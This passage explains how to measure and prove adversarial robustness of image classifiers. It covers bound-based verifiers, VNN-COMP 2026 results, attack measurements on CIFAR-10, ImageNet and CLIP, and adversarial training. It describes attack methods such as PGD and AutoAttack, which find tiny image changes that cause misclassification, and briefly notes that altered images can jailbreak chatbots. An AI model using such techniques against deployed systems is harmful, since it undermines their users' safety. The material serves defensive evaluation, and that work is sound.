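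Testing more images reduces sampling error, which can make the estimate too high or too low, but not the error from a weak attack, which can only make it too high. Croce and Hein tested k-Winners-Take-All on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and AutoAttack gave an estimate of 18.50%, with a 95% interval extending less than one point either way. But 30 restarts of Square Attack showed that this estimate was at least 11 points too high.

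## How can constancy over a whole ball be proved?

A proof of local constancy has to cover every input in the ball, including the ones that no attack has tried. Verifiers, the programs that look for such proofs, usually work with the margin. Let c be the label that the classifier gives to x, and let z_j(x′) be the network's output for class j at an input x′ in the ball. The margin at x′ is

m(x′) = z_c(x′) − max_{j≠c} z_j(x′)

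The label at x′ is c whenever the margin there is positive, so local constancy holds if the lowest margin over the ball is above zero. Finding the exact lowest margin can be very slow, so many verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a number that the margin can't fall below anywhere in the ball. A positive lower bound is a certificate of local constancy, but a negative one is inconclusive because the bound may be too loose.

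### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), short for rectified linear unit, to the numbers in each layer. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

s(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3

The sign of s determines whether the label is "positive" or "negative". At x = (0.5, 0.3), the score s is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the label is positive and s serves as the margin.

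To find how far the inputs can move in the ℓ∞ norm before the label changes, we can compute the lowest score s in the ball of radius ε around x. Near x, x₁ + x₂ is positive, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ReLU term subtracts the larger of x₁ − x₂ and 0, so s is the smaller of 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂, minus 0.3. Within the ball, 2x₂ can fall to 0.6 − 2ε and x₁ + x₂ to 0.8 − 2ε. The lowest score is therefore 0.3 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.15. At ε = 0.2, the point (0.5, 0.1) is a counterexample, with a score of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1.

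Testing points may find that counterexample, but even infinitely many tests can miss it. At ε = 0.2, the score is 0.3 at every point where x₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ is unchanged, although (0.5, 0.1) has the other label. Random points are better spread but still leave gaps. At ε = 0.151, the negative label covers a third of one percent of the ball, and 100 random points would all miss it 72% of the time.

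A tool called SobolBox shows how well testing can do anyway. It is one of the entrants in an annual contest for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the promising ones, and declares a property proved if none of the outputs it has computed violate it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that the tool may certify something false. All 20 of its claimed proofs on networks with two inputs agreed with those of the leading verifiers, but two of its answers on a benchmark with five inputs were wrong.

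### Why exact checking is hard

The exact calculation above was easy because there were only two ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is linear and standard methods find its lowest margin quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

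Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input with a given property is NP-complete. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. The task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause.

With a small change, the construction applies directly to a margin over a ball. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, centred where every input is 0.5. For a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃, each equal to some x or to 1 − x, the network computes ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is zero if the clause holds and 1 if it doesn't. For each variable, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive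 in between. The margin s is the sum of all these terms. It is positive at the centre, never negative, and zero only where the inputs satisfy the whole formula. So the margin stays positive over the ball exactly when the formula has no solution, and a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

(Katz and colleagues print a different expression for ruling out the values between 0 and 1: max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) for a tiny δ, with the requirement that the result lie between 0 and δ. This doesn't work as printed, because x = 0.5 gives zero and passes. The term x − ReLU(2x − 1) repairs the argument.)

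The result concerns the worst case. In a small ball, many ReLUs stay either active or inactive throughout, so a verifier doesn't have to consider both states for them.

### Intervals and Lipschitz constants

Interval bound propagation is about the cheapest way to get a lower bound. It replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it, and works forward from the inputs:

- x₁ lies in [0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε] and x₂ in [0.3 − ε, 0.3 + ε].
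- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.8 − 2ε, 0.8 + 2ε] and x₁ − x₂ in [0.2 − 2ε, 0.2 + 2ε].
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is therefore at least 0.8 − 2ε, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 0.2 + 2ε.
- So s is at least (0.8 − 2ε) − (0.2 + 2ε) − 0.3 = 0.3 − 4ε.

This certifies every ε below 0.075, which is half the true limit. The method falls short because it treats the ranges of the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on x₁. It combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, which occurs when x₁ is at the bottom of its range, with the largest value of the second, which occurs when x₁ is at the top. No single input produces both values.

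A Lipschitz constant gives another bound. If s can change by at most L per unit of ℓ∞ distance, a score of 0.3 stays positive for every ε below 0.3/L. For a layer that takes weighted sums, the ℓ∞ constant is the largest total of absolute weights in any one sum. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so its constant is 2. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. The last step subtracts one number from another, so its constant is also 2. Multiplying the three constants gives L = 4 and a certified limit of 0.3/4 = 0.075.

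The true constant is 2. Where both ReLUs are active, s = 2x₂ − 0.3, which changes by 2 per unit of x₂. Where only the first is active, s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which changes by 2 when both inputs increase by 1. With L = 2 the limit is 0.15, which is correct. The product is twice the true constant because it combines the worst case for the first layer with the worst case for the last, though no single change to the input produces both.

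Interval bounds are at least as tight as this product in the ℓ∞ norm, and they are tighter if some ReLU stays inactive over the whole ball. But both methods somewhat overestimate how much each layer's output can change, and in a deep network these errors multiply. If each of ten layers doubled the overestimate, the certified radius would be about a thousand times too small.

### Bounding with straight lines

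Linear relaxation uses the fact that the two ReLUs share an input. It bounds each ReLU by a straight line instead of a range, so that terms in x₁ can cancel. CROWN, a 2018 method, carries such lines through a whole network.

Suppose we already know that the input z of some ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive, the ReLU is active throughout the ball and ReLU(z) = z. If u is negative, ReLU(z) = 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph has a bend inside the range. The straight line joining the two ends of the graph lies above it:

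ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

From below, ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, both ReLUs are active over the whole ball if ε is at most 0.1. The x₁ terms then cancel, so s = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.3, and the lower bound is exactly 0.3 − 2ε.

At ε = 0.12, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.04 to 0.44, so the second ReLU is unstable. Its upper line is (0.44/0.48)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.04). Substituting this line into s gives

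s ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.337

The lowest value of a linear function over an ℓ∞ ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Here that is 0.28 − 0.12 × 2 = 0.04. The true minimum is 0.06, and interval bounds give −0.18. For other radii above 0.1, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.4 − 3ε, so the straight lines certify every ε below 0.133.

### Splitting into cases

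The remaining gap comes from one unstable ReLU, and considering its two states separately removes the gap. If x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, then s = 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.3 − 2ε. If x₁ − x₂ is at most zero, then s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.5 − 2ε. Both bounds are positive for every ε below 0.15, so the proof holds up to the true limit.

| Lower bound on s at | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.14 | ε = 0.20 |
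|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| Linear relaxation and one split | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

Branch and bound applies the same idea to large networks. The verifier computes a bound for the whole ball, and if the bound is negative, it splits an unstable ReLU into its two states and bounds each half. It discards the halves with positive bounds and keeps splitting the others. Apart from rounding errors, the method is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The number of cases can double with every split, so good bounds are important for ending branches early.

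α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines branch and bound with linear relaxation on graphics processors. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the program adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The β refers to extra variables that bring the condition of each split, such as "x₁ − x₂ is at least zero", into the bound. The example didn't need either refinement. Its unstable ReLU enters s with a minus sign, so only the upper line matters, and each half has a good enough bound without using the condition of the split.

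Mixed-integer programming hands the cases to a general optimiser. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, we add a variable d that must be 0 or 1 and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

These conditions force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. The optimiser then minimises the margin. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions allow exactly the region between the ReLU's graph and the straight line above it. This easier problem is a linear relaxation, and some optimisers start from it. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

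SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers instead search for an input in the ball with a margin of zero or less. If one exists, the solver returns "satisfiable" with that input as a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily lets their values violate the ReLU's equation. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two states only if the repairs don't work. Katz and colleagues report that many ReLUs never need splitting, which cut the search by an order of magnitude or more.

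Verifiers have improved a lot since then. The original runs on the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### Networks built for easy proofs

The product of layer constants can be tight. In the ℓ2 norm, the first layer of the example multiplies every distance by exactly √2, and the last step also has a constant of √2. Their product, 2, is the true constant, so this method gives the correct ℓ2 limit of 0.15. A Lipschitz certificate can be both quick to compute and useful if the layers are designed to keep the product tight.

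Prach and Lampert train networks in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, so the outputs can't move further than the input does. They rescale the weights to ensure this. They also replace ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts each pair of numbers and so keeps information that ReLU would discard.

To certify an input at radius ε for such a network, it is enough to check that the highest output exceeds the second highest by more than √2·ε. If the whole list of outputs moves by a distance of at most ε, the gap between these two shrinks most when the highest falls and the second highest rises by ε/√2 each, which reduces the gap by 2ε/√2 = √2·ε. At the radius that Prach and Lampert use, 36/255, the required gap is about 0.2.

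This test takes one run of the network, whereas branch and bound may take many minutes. However, Prach and Lampert find that such networks need far more training data to do well. The test is also conservative, so a lead of less than 0.2 doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

### The CLEVER score

For an ordinary network, the product of layer constants is usually much too large to be useful, and the true constant is hard to compute. Weng and colleagues at IBM Research proposed the CLEVER score in 2018 to get around this. CLEVER samples inputs in the ball and measures how steeply the margin changes at each one. It then fits a probability distribution for extreme values to the largest slopes and uses the fit to guess the largest slope anywhere in the ball. The score is the margin at x divided by that guess.

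The result is an estimate of the distance to the nearest label change, and it can be too high. In the two-input example, the slope is 2 throughout the ball of radius 0.15, so the score would be 0.15, which is correct. Suppose three more ReLUs cut a V-shaped notch into s at x₂ = 0.25, 0.0001 wide and 0.4 deep. At the bottom of the notch, s = 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the label changes at a distance of about 0.05. If CLEVER sampled 500 random points from the ball, there would be about an 85% chance that they all missed the notch. In that case, the largest slope in the sample would still be 2 and the score would still be 0.15, about three times the true distance.

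A Lipschitz bound computed from the weights might be far too high, but it would be at least 8,000, the slope of the notch. CLEVER may be useful for comparing networks that are too large to verify, but a score above ε doesn't prove local constancy.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides proofs without examining the inside of the network, but they are proofs about a different classifier. Starting from a base classifier f, it defines a smoothed classifier h:

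h(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is highest

Here η is random noise, drawn separately for each input number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In other words, h takes a vote among noisy copies of x. If the two most likely labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, then h keeps its label throughout the ℓ2 ball of radius

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If we know only p₁, we can assume the worst case, p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.99, this is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58.

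The formula comes from finding the base classifier that would make h least stable for a given p₁. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which x moves, and x starts Φ⁻¹(p₁) standard deviations of the noise away from it. Moving x a distance r towards the boundary reduces this gap by r/σ standard deviations, and the vote is tied when the gap reaches zero. The two-input network is almost this worst case, because its nearest boundary is the straight line x₂ = 0.15. With σ = 0.1, about 93.3% of noisy copies of (0.5, 0.3) get the positive label. This corresponds to a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, so the certified radius is again about 0.15.

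For a real network, nobody can compute p₁ exactly. Instead, one classifies many noisy copies and uses statistics to find a value that p₁ almost certainly exceeds. The certificate therefore has a failure probability, which the user chooses in advance. If 1,000 copies all get the same label and the failure probability is 0.1%, we can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. A radius of 0.95 would take 100,000 copies, all with the same label. If someone certifies 10,000 images at this failure probability, an average of up to ten certificates may rest on an overestimate of p₁.

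Using the raw share of votes instead would be a mistake, because if all 1,000 copies agree, the raw estimate of p₁ is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. Prach and Lampert's smoothing figures are not certificates, because they use the raw estimate from 1,000 copies. They say that they only want an estimate of robust performance.

The certificate also doesn't apply to f, which may have adversarial examples very close to x. Nor does it quite apply to the system used in practice, which votes over a finite number of copies and can occasionally get the wrong result. The certified ball is also an ℓ2 ball, and on a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 2.7/255.

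### Certified accuracy on real networks

An attack and a set of proofs can together bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. Both figures are available for one network listed on RobustBench, a five-layer model from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). It classifies 44.73% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a radius of 8/255, 32.24% of the test images have a proof of robustness, and 32.64% survive AutoAttack. The bounds differ by 0.4 percentage points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images.

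The same figures show only that R is between 32.24% and 87.91%, because they leave out the 55.27% of images that the network misclassifies.

Kaulen trained six newer networks for VNN-COMP 2026 and describes them as state-of-the-art among networks with certificates. He used MTL-IBP, a training method that combines the loss on attacked images with a loss from interval bounds. This makes the network easier to bound. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

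| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

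At 8/255, the better network has about 12 points more accuracy than the 2020 network but only 3 points more certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy of 35.49% is less than half of the 73.71% accuracy that the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench keeps under AutoAttack. For most of the images that survive AutoAttack, nobody has found either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example.

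The certified figures at 2/255 show that the narrower network is easier to verify than the wide one, but not which is more robust, because of the images in the undecided column. The wide network's certified figure is almost six points lower, but if every undecided image turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 images undecided, which at 1,000 seconds each is about 35 days of computing.

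### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits, on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

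In the regular track, which had 3,373 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. It therefore solved 94% of the problems, though many of the problems involve small networks or tasks other than image classification. Vibecheck came a close second, with 3,108 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

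One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much of this comes from splitting. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, tries linear relaxation if PGD fails, and then stops without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 classes, each tool found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN found 127 proofs and SuperSimple found none. Some of the difference may be due to engineering, since SuperSimple is deliberately basic, but counterexamples still seem much easier to find than proofs.

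PGD did fail badly on one benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples where PGD tends to miss them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples and SuperSimple found none.

### When a proof is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT gave 94. The SAT ReLU benchmark checks for such errors by using the 3-SAT construction to turn 100 generated formulas into networks. Fifty of the formulas have solutions and 50 don't, so the right answers are known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

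On most benchmarks, the right answers are not known, so a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, for instance, claimed proofs for all 200 problems on a benchmark of vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Its proofs may well be correct, but ten of its answers on other benchmarks were incorrect.

Even a program without bugs can produce a false proof, because computers round numbers. For example, the two-input network's exact score at (0.5, 0.15) is zero, but ordinary 64-bit arithmetic computes 0.65 − 0.35 − 0.3 as about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, a positive number. A verifier that used this result would certify ε = 0.15, although the margin reaches zero there. This error is tiny, but a real verifier adds up millions of rounded numbers, often with 32-bit arithmetic, whose rounding errors are hundreds of millions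 of times larger. A proof is probably safe if its lower bound is well above zero, but it may not be if the bound is only barely positive.

Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up solves this, because the computed range then always contains the exact one. It slows the computation, and few developers promise it. For PyRAT, which came third, the developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors but make no such claim for graphics processors.

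Many verifiers reason about the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the network that people run rounds at every step, and its results can depend on the software and the order of the additions, so the proof may not cover it. Ladner and colleagues faced this problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so the organisers could count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as correct. In 2026, the altered input had to lie strictly inside the permitted region, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

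Anyone who accepts a claimed proof currently has to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the contest is to require each tool to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

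## How robust are accurate networks when measured?

The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench is a WideResNet-28-10, a widely used design for image classification, with no defence. It labels 9,478 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, AutoAttack finds an adversarial example for every one of the 9,478. The same network scores 0.00% in RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking, which uses a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, moves each colour value by about 2.3 brightness levels.

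With a robust accuracy of zero, the network has an epsilon-robustness score of at most 5.22% in both norms.

The choice of test images doesn't explain the result. RobustBench uses all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and a fixed set of 5,000 for ImageNet, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). If none of 10,000 randomly chosen images survives, we can be 95% confident that the true share that survives is below about 0.03%.

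### The first experiments

Szegedy and colleagues reported failures of this kind in 2013. For each image, they used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network output a wrong label of their choice. They tested networks for handwritten digits and AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training images. Szegedy and colleagues reported the average size of the changes, so their results don't give a robust accuracy at a fixed radius.

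Goodfellow and colleagues used a fixed radius when they introduced the fast gradient sign method in 2014. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, one of their MNIST networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits. When they trained the same kind of network on a mixture of original and altered digits, the error on altered digits fell to 17.9%. Both error rates come from a single-step attack, and a stronger attack at the same radius would probably have raised the second network's error well above 17.9%. Researchers still train networks on altered examples to make them more robust.

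### How small a change is enough?

A radius of 8/255 is only a convention, and Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that it is unrealistically large. But ordinary networks fail at much smaller radii.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tested an ordinarily trained ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with 89.2% accuracy. They ran several attacks on the first 1,000 test images, some with 100 restarts. Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack against an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 with 87% accuracy, using 1,500 images. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy under any single attack for the first network, and the share of images on which AutoAttack failed for the second.

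| ℓ∞ radius | Ten-layer network, robust accuracy | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | – | 76.86% |
| 1/255 | 55.6% | 43.61% |
| 1.5/255 | 37.4% | – |
| 2/255 | 21.2% | 5.59% |
| 2.5/255 | 11.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 5.4% | – |
| 4/255 | – | 0.00% |

One brightness level, 1/255, is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. At that radius the ten-layer network has already lost 34 percentage points of accuracy, and about half of its correct answers are gone at roughly 1.3/255. (The attacks can also move a value by a fraction of a level, so some of the altered images would change slightly if someone saved them as ordinary files.)

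The last column isn't quite robust accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% for a network that is wrong on 13% of images before any attack, so they either left those images out or counted them as successes. Robust accuracy at 1/255 is about 38% if they left them out and 44% if they counted them. At 2/255 it is 5% or 6%, so the ambiguity hardly matters when robust accuracy is that low.

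All these figures are upper bounds, and a poor attack would have hidden the collapse. Even after 50 restarts, DAA, one of the attacks that Croce and Hein ran, left the ten-layer network with 54.4% accuracy at 3/255, ten times the figure in the table.

The ten-layer network's ℓ2 results on 500 images also fall as the radius grows, from 67.6% at 0.1 to 41.8% at 0.2 and 8.0% at 0.4.

The radius at which accuracy collapses depends on the data. Croce and Hein's ordinarily trained MNIST network, with an accuracy of 98.7%, kept 91.9% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, which is nearly 8 brightness levels. It kept 40.4% at 0.07 and 2.4% at 0.11. The radius that removes half of the correct answers is about 16 levels, a dozen times larger than for the CIFAR-10 network. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, which may be why the network withstands larger changes.

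### Larger images

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and networks for larger images tend to do worse at the same radius. Lorenz and colleagues trained more WideResNets to tell apart four hair colours in celebrity photographs, at three image sizes. They did the same with ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures below are AutoAttack's success rates.

| Photographs | Width in pixels | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
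|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, 4 classes | 32 | 10.91% | 27.70% | 68.26% | 99.43% |
| Celebrities, 4 classes | 64 | 28.14% | 69.94% | 99.31% | 100% |
| Celebrities, 4 classes | 128 | 61.98% | 98.02% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 32 | 92.78% | 99.67% | 100% | 99.95% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 64 | 98.40% | 99.95% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 128 | 100% | 100% | 98.47% | 100% |

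Doubling the width of a picture quadruples the number of colour values, and the ℓ∞ ball allows all of them to change at once. Each image size needed its own network, so size isn't the only thing that differs between rows, but for the celebrity photographs the success rate rises with size at every radius until it reaches 100%. The ImageNet networks fail even at half a brightness level. (The dip to 98.47% can't mean that the network is more robust at 2/255 than at 1/255, because the larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one. The attack must have missed some, or the sample of images was different.)

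RobustBench's radius for ImageNet is 4/255. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports on an undefended network that labels 70.12% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Several attacks, at radii from 2/255 to 16/255, reduced its accuracy to between 0 and 3.1%. Its epsilon-robustness score at 4/255 is therefore at most 33%. This limit is much looser than the CIFAR-10 network's because this network makes many more mistakes.

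### Do newer networks escape?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. Training makes the embeddings of matching images and captions similar. To classify a photograph, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the photograph's. An attack changes the image so that its embedding moves away from that of the right sentence.

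Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, tested undefended CLIP with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The last column below gives the highest possible value of R, which is the robust accuracy plus the share of wrong answers.

| Test set | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | R is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 1.15% | 41.46% |
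| Caltech101 (objects) | 85.66% | 14.67% | 29.01% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.44% | 1.04% | 13.60% |
| Flowers102 | 65.46% | 1.14% | 35.68% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.02% | 0.02% | 48.00% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 20.10% | 0.00% | 79.90% |

A fairly short search finds changes of one brightness level that make CLIP misclassify nearly all the images it had classified correctly in five of these test sets, and most of them in Caltech101. At the same radius, the ten-layer CIFAR-10 network still had a robust accuracy above 50%.

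The limit on R is loosest for the aircraft photographs, because CLIP mislabels four in five of them, but the true value of R seems unlikely to be near 79.90%.

Liu and colleagues note that most widely used vision-language models build on published encoders such as CLIP, so an attacker can compute gradients through them. The table covers only classification. A jailbreak, in which an altered image or prompt gets a chatbot to break its rules, has no fixed list of labels, so its success rate isn't comparable with 1 − RA.

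Some defences leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and do extra computation on each image when classifying it. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests one of these, TTE, against ten-step PGD on 12 datasets. TTE preserved CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images, but average robust accuracy fell below 10% by an epsilon of 4/255 and was close to zero at 16/255.

Liu and colleagues also keep the encoders unchanged but add small trained components that adjust the image and text embeddings to each other. They report a robust accuracy of 58.42% on ImageNet at 1/255 and an accuracy of 65.96%, which is higher than CLIP's. Their attacker has full access to the defence but uses only ten steps of PGD. This is weak evidence for so large a gain, because the system combines its predictions for 32 randomly altered copies of each image, and AutoAttack has lowered the reported figures of most randomised defences by more than ten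 points.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, makes the more surprising claim that changing only the last step of an ordinary network can make it far more robust. Wang trained two versions of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. One had the usual final layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the network's features. The other picked the class whose centre was nearest to the features in ℓ2 distance. Under Auto-PGD, the usual version's accuracy collapsed at a very small radius, while the nearest-centre version kept a high accuracy. The collapse is consistent with the results above. The nearest-centre result needs more testing, because ClusTR also picked the nearest centre and did well under PGD, but the leaderboard's ClusTR network had a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

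### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ in the ball can cause, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep this loss low. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the same objective for CLIP in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, with cross-entropy as L.

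Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack:

1. Take a batch of training images and run a few steps of PGD on each, with the current weights.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their true labels.
3. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, treating the altered images as fixed.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The weights have changed, so the attack has to start afresh.

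Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because, with ten steps of PGD, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

The objective is directly linked to robust accuracy. If the cross-entropy at a point is below log 2, about 0.69, the network gives the true label more than half of the probability and therefore predicts it. So an image whose inner maximum is below log 2 keeps its correct label over the whole ball. But PGD may not find the maximum, so a low training loss doesn't certify robustness, and it is computed on training images, not test images.

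Madry and colleagues' 2018 network, a WideResNet-34-10, has an accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% at 8/255. Ordinary training gives 94.78% and zero, so their network loses about 8 points of accuracy and gains 44 points of robust accuracy. Training with less compute can produce similar robustness. *Fast is better than free*, a 2020 paper, replaced the multi-step attack used in training with a single step from a random starting point, and RobustBench lists its network at 43.21% robust accuracy.

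Croce and Hein also trained their ten-layer design adversarially, which gave an accuracy of 79.4%. At 2/255 this network's accuracy was 65.5%, against 21.2% for the ordinary one. It fell to 48.9% at 4/255, 34.6% at 6/255, 23.3% at 8/255 and 14.4% at 10/255. Where the attack succeeded, the average change needed was about 6 brightness levels, up from about 1.5 for the ordinary network. At least on CIFAR-10, adversarial training therefore makes accuracy collapse more gradually and at larger changes.

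On MNIST, accuracy still collapses abruptly. Madry and colleagues trained a network at a radius of 0.3, and in Croce and Hein's tests it kept 87.2% accuracy at that radius, 64.2% at 0.325 and only 11.7% at 0.35. Testing only at 0.3 would not reveal this drop.

### Adversarial training for CLIP

Training CLIP from scratch on altered images would be expensive, so researchers usually fine-tune the finished model, which means training its image encoder a little further. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They fine-tuned each version on ImageNet for five passes through the data, using two steps of PGD at 1/255 for the adversarial versions, and then tested with ten steps at the same radius.

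| Version of CLIP | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet robust accuracy | Oxford Pets accuracy | Oxford Pets robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.69% | 1.15% | 87.44% | 1.04% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.24% | 0.93% | 84.14% | 2.10% |
| TeCoA | 34.89% | 18.89% | 62.12% | 38.35% |
| PMG-AFT | 36.12% | 21.43% | 65.88% | 41.18% |
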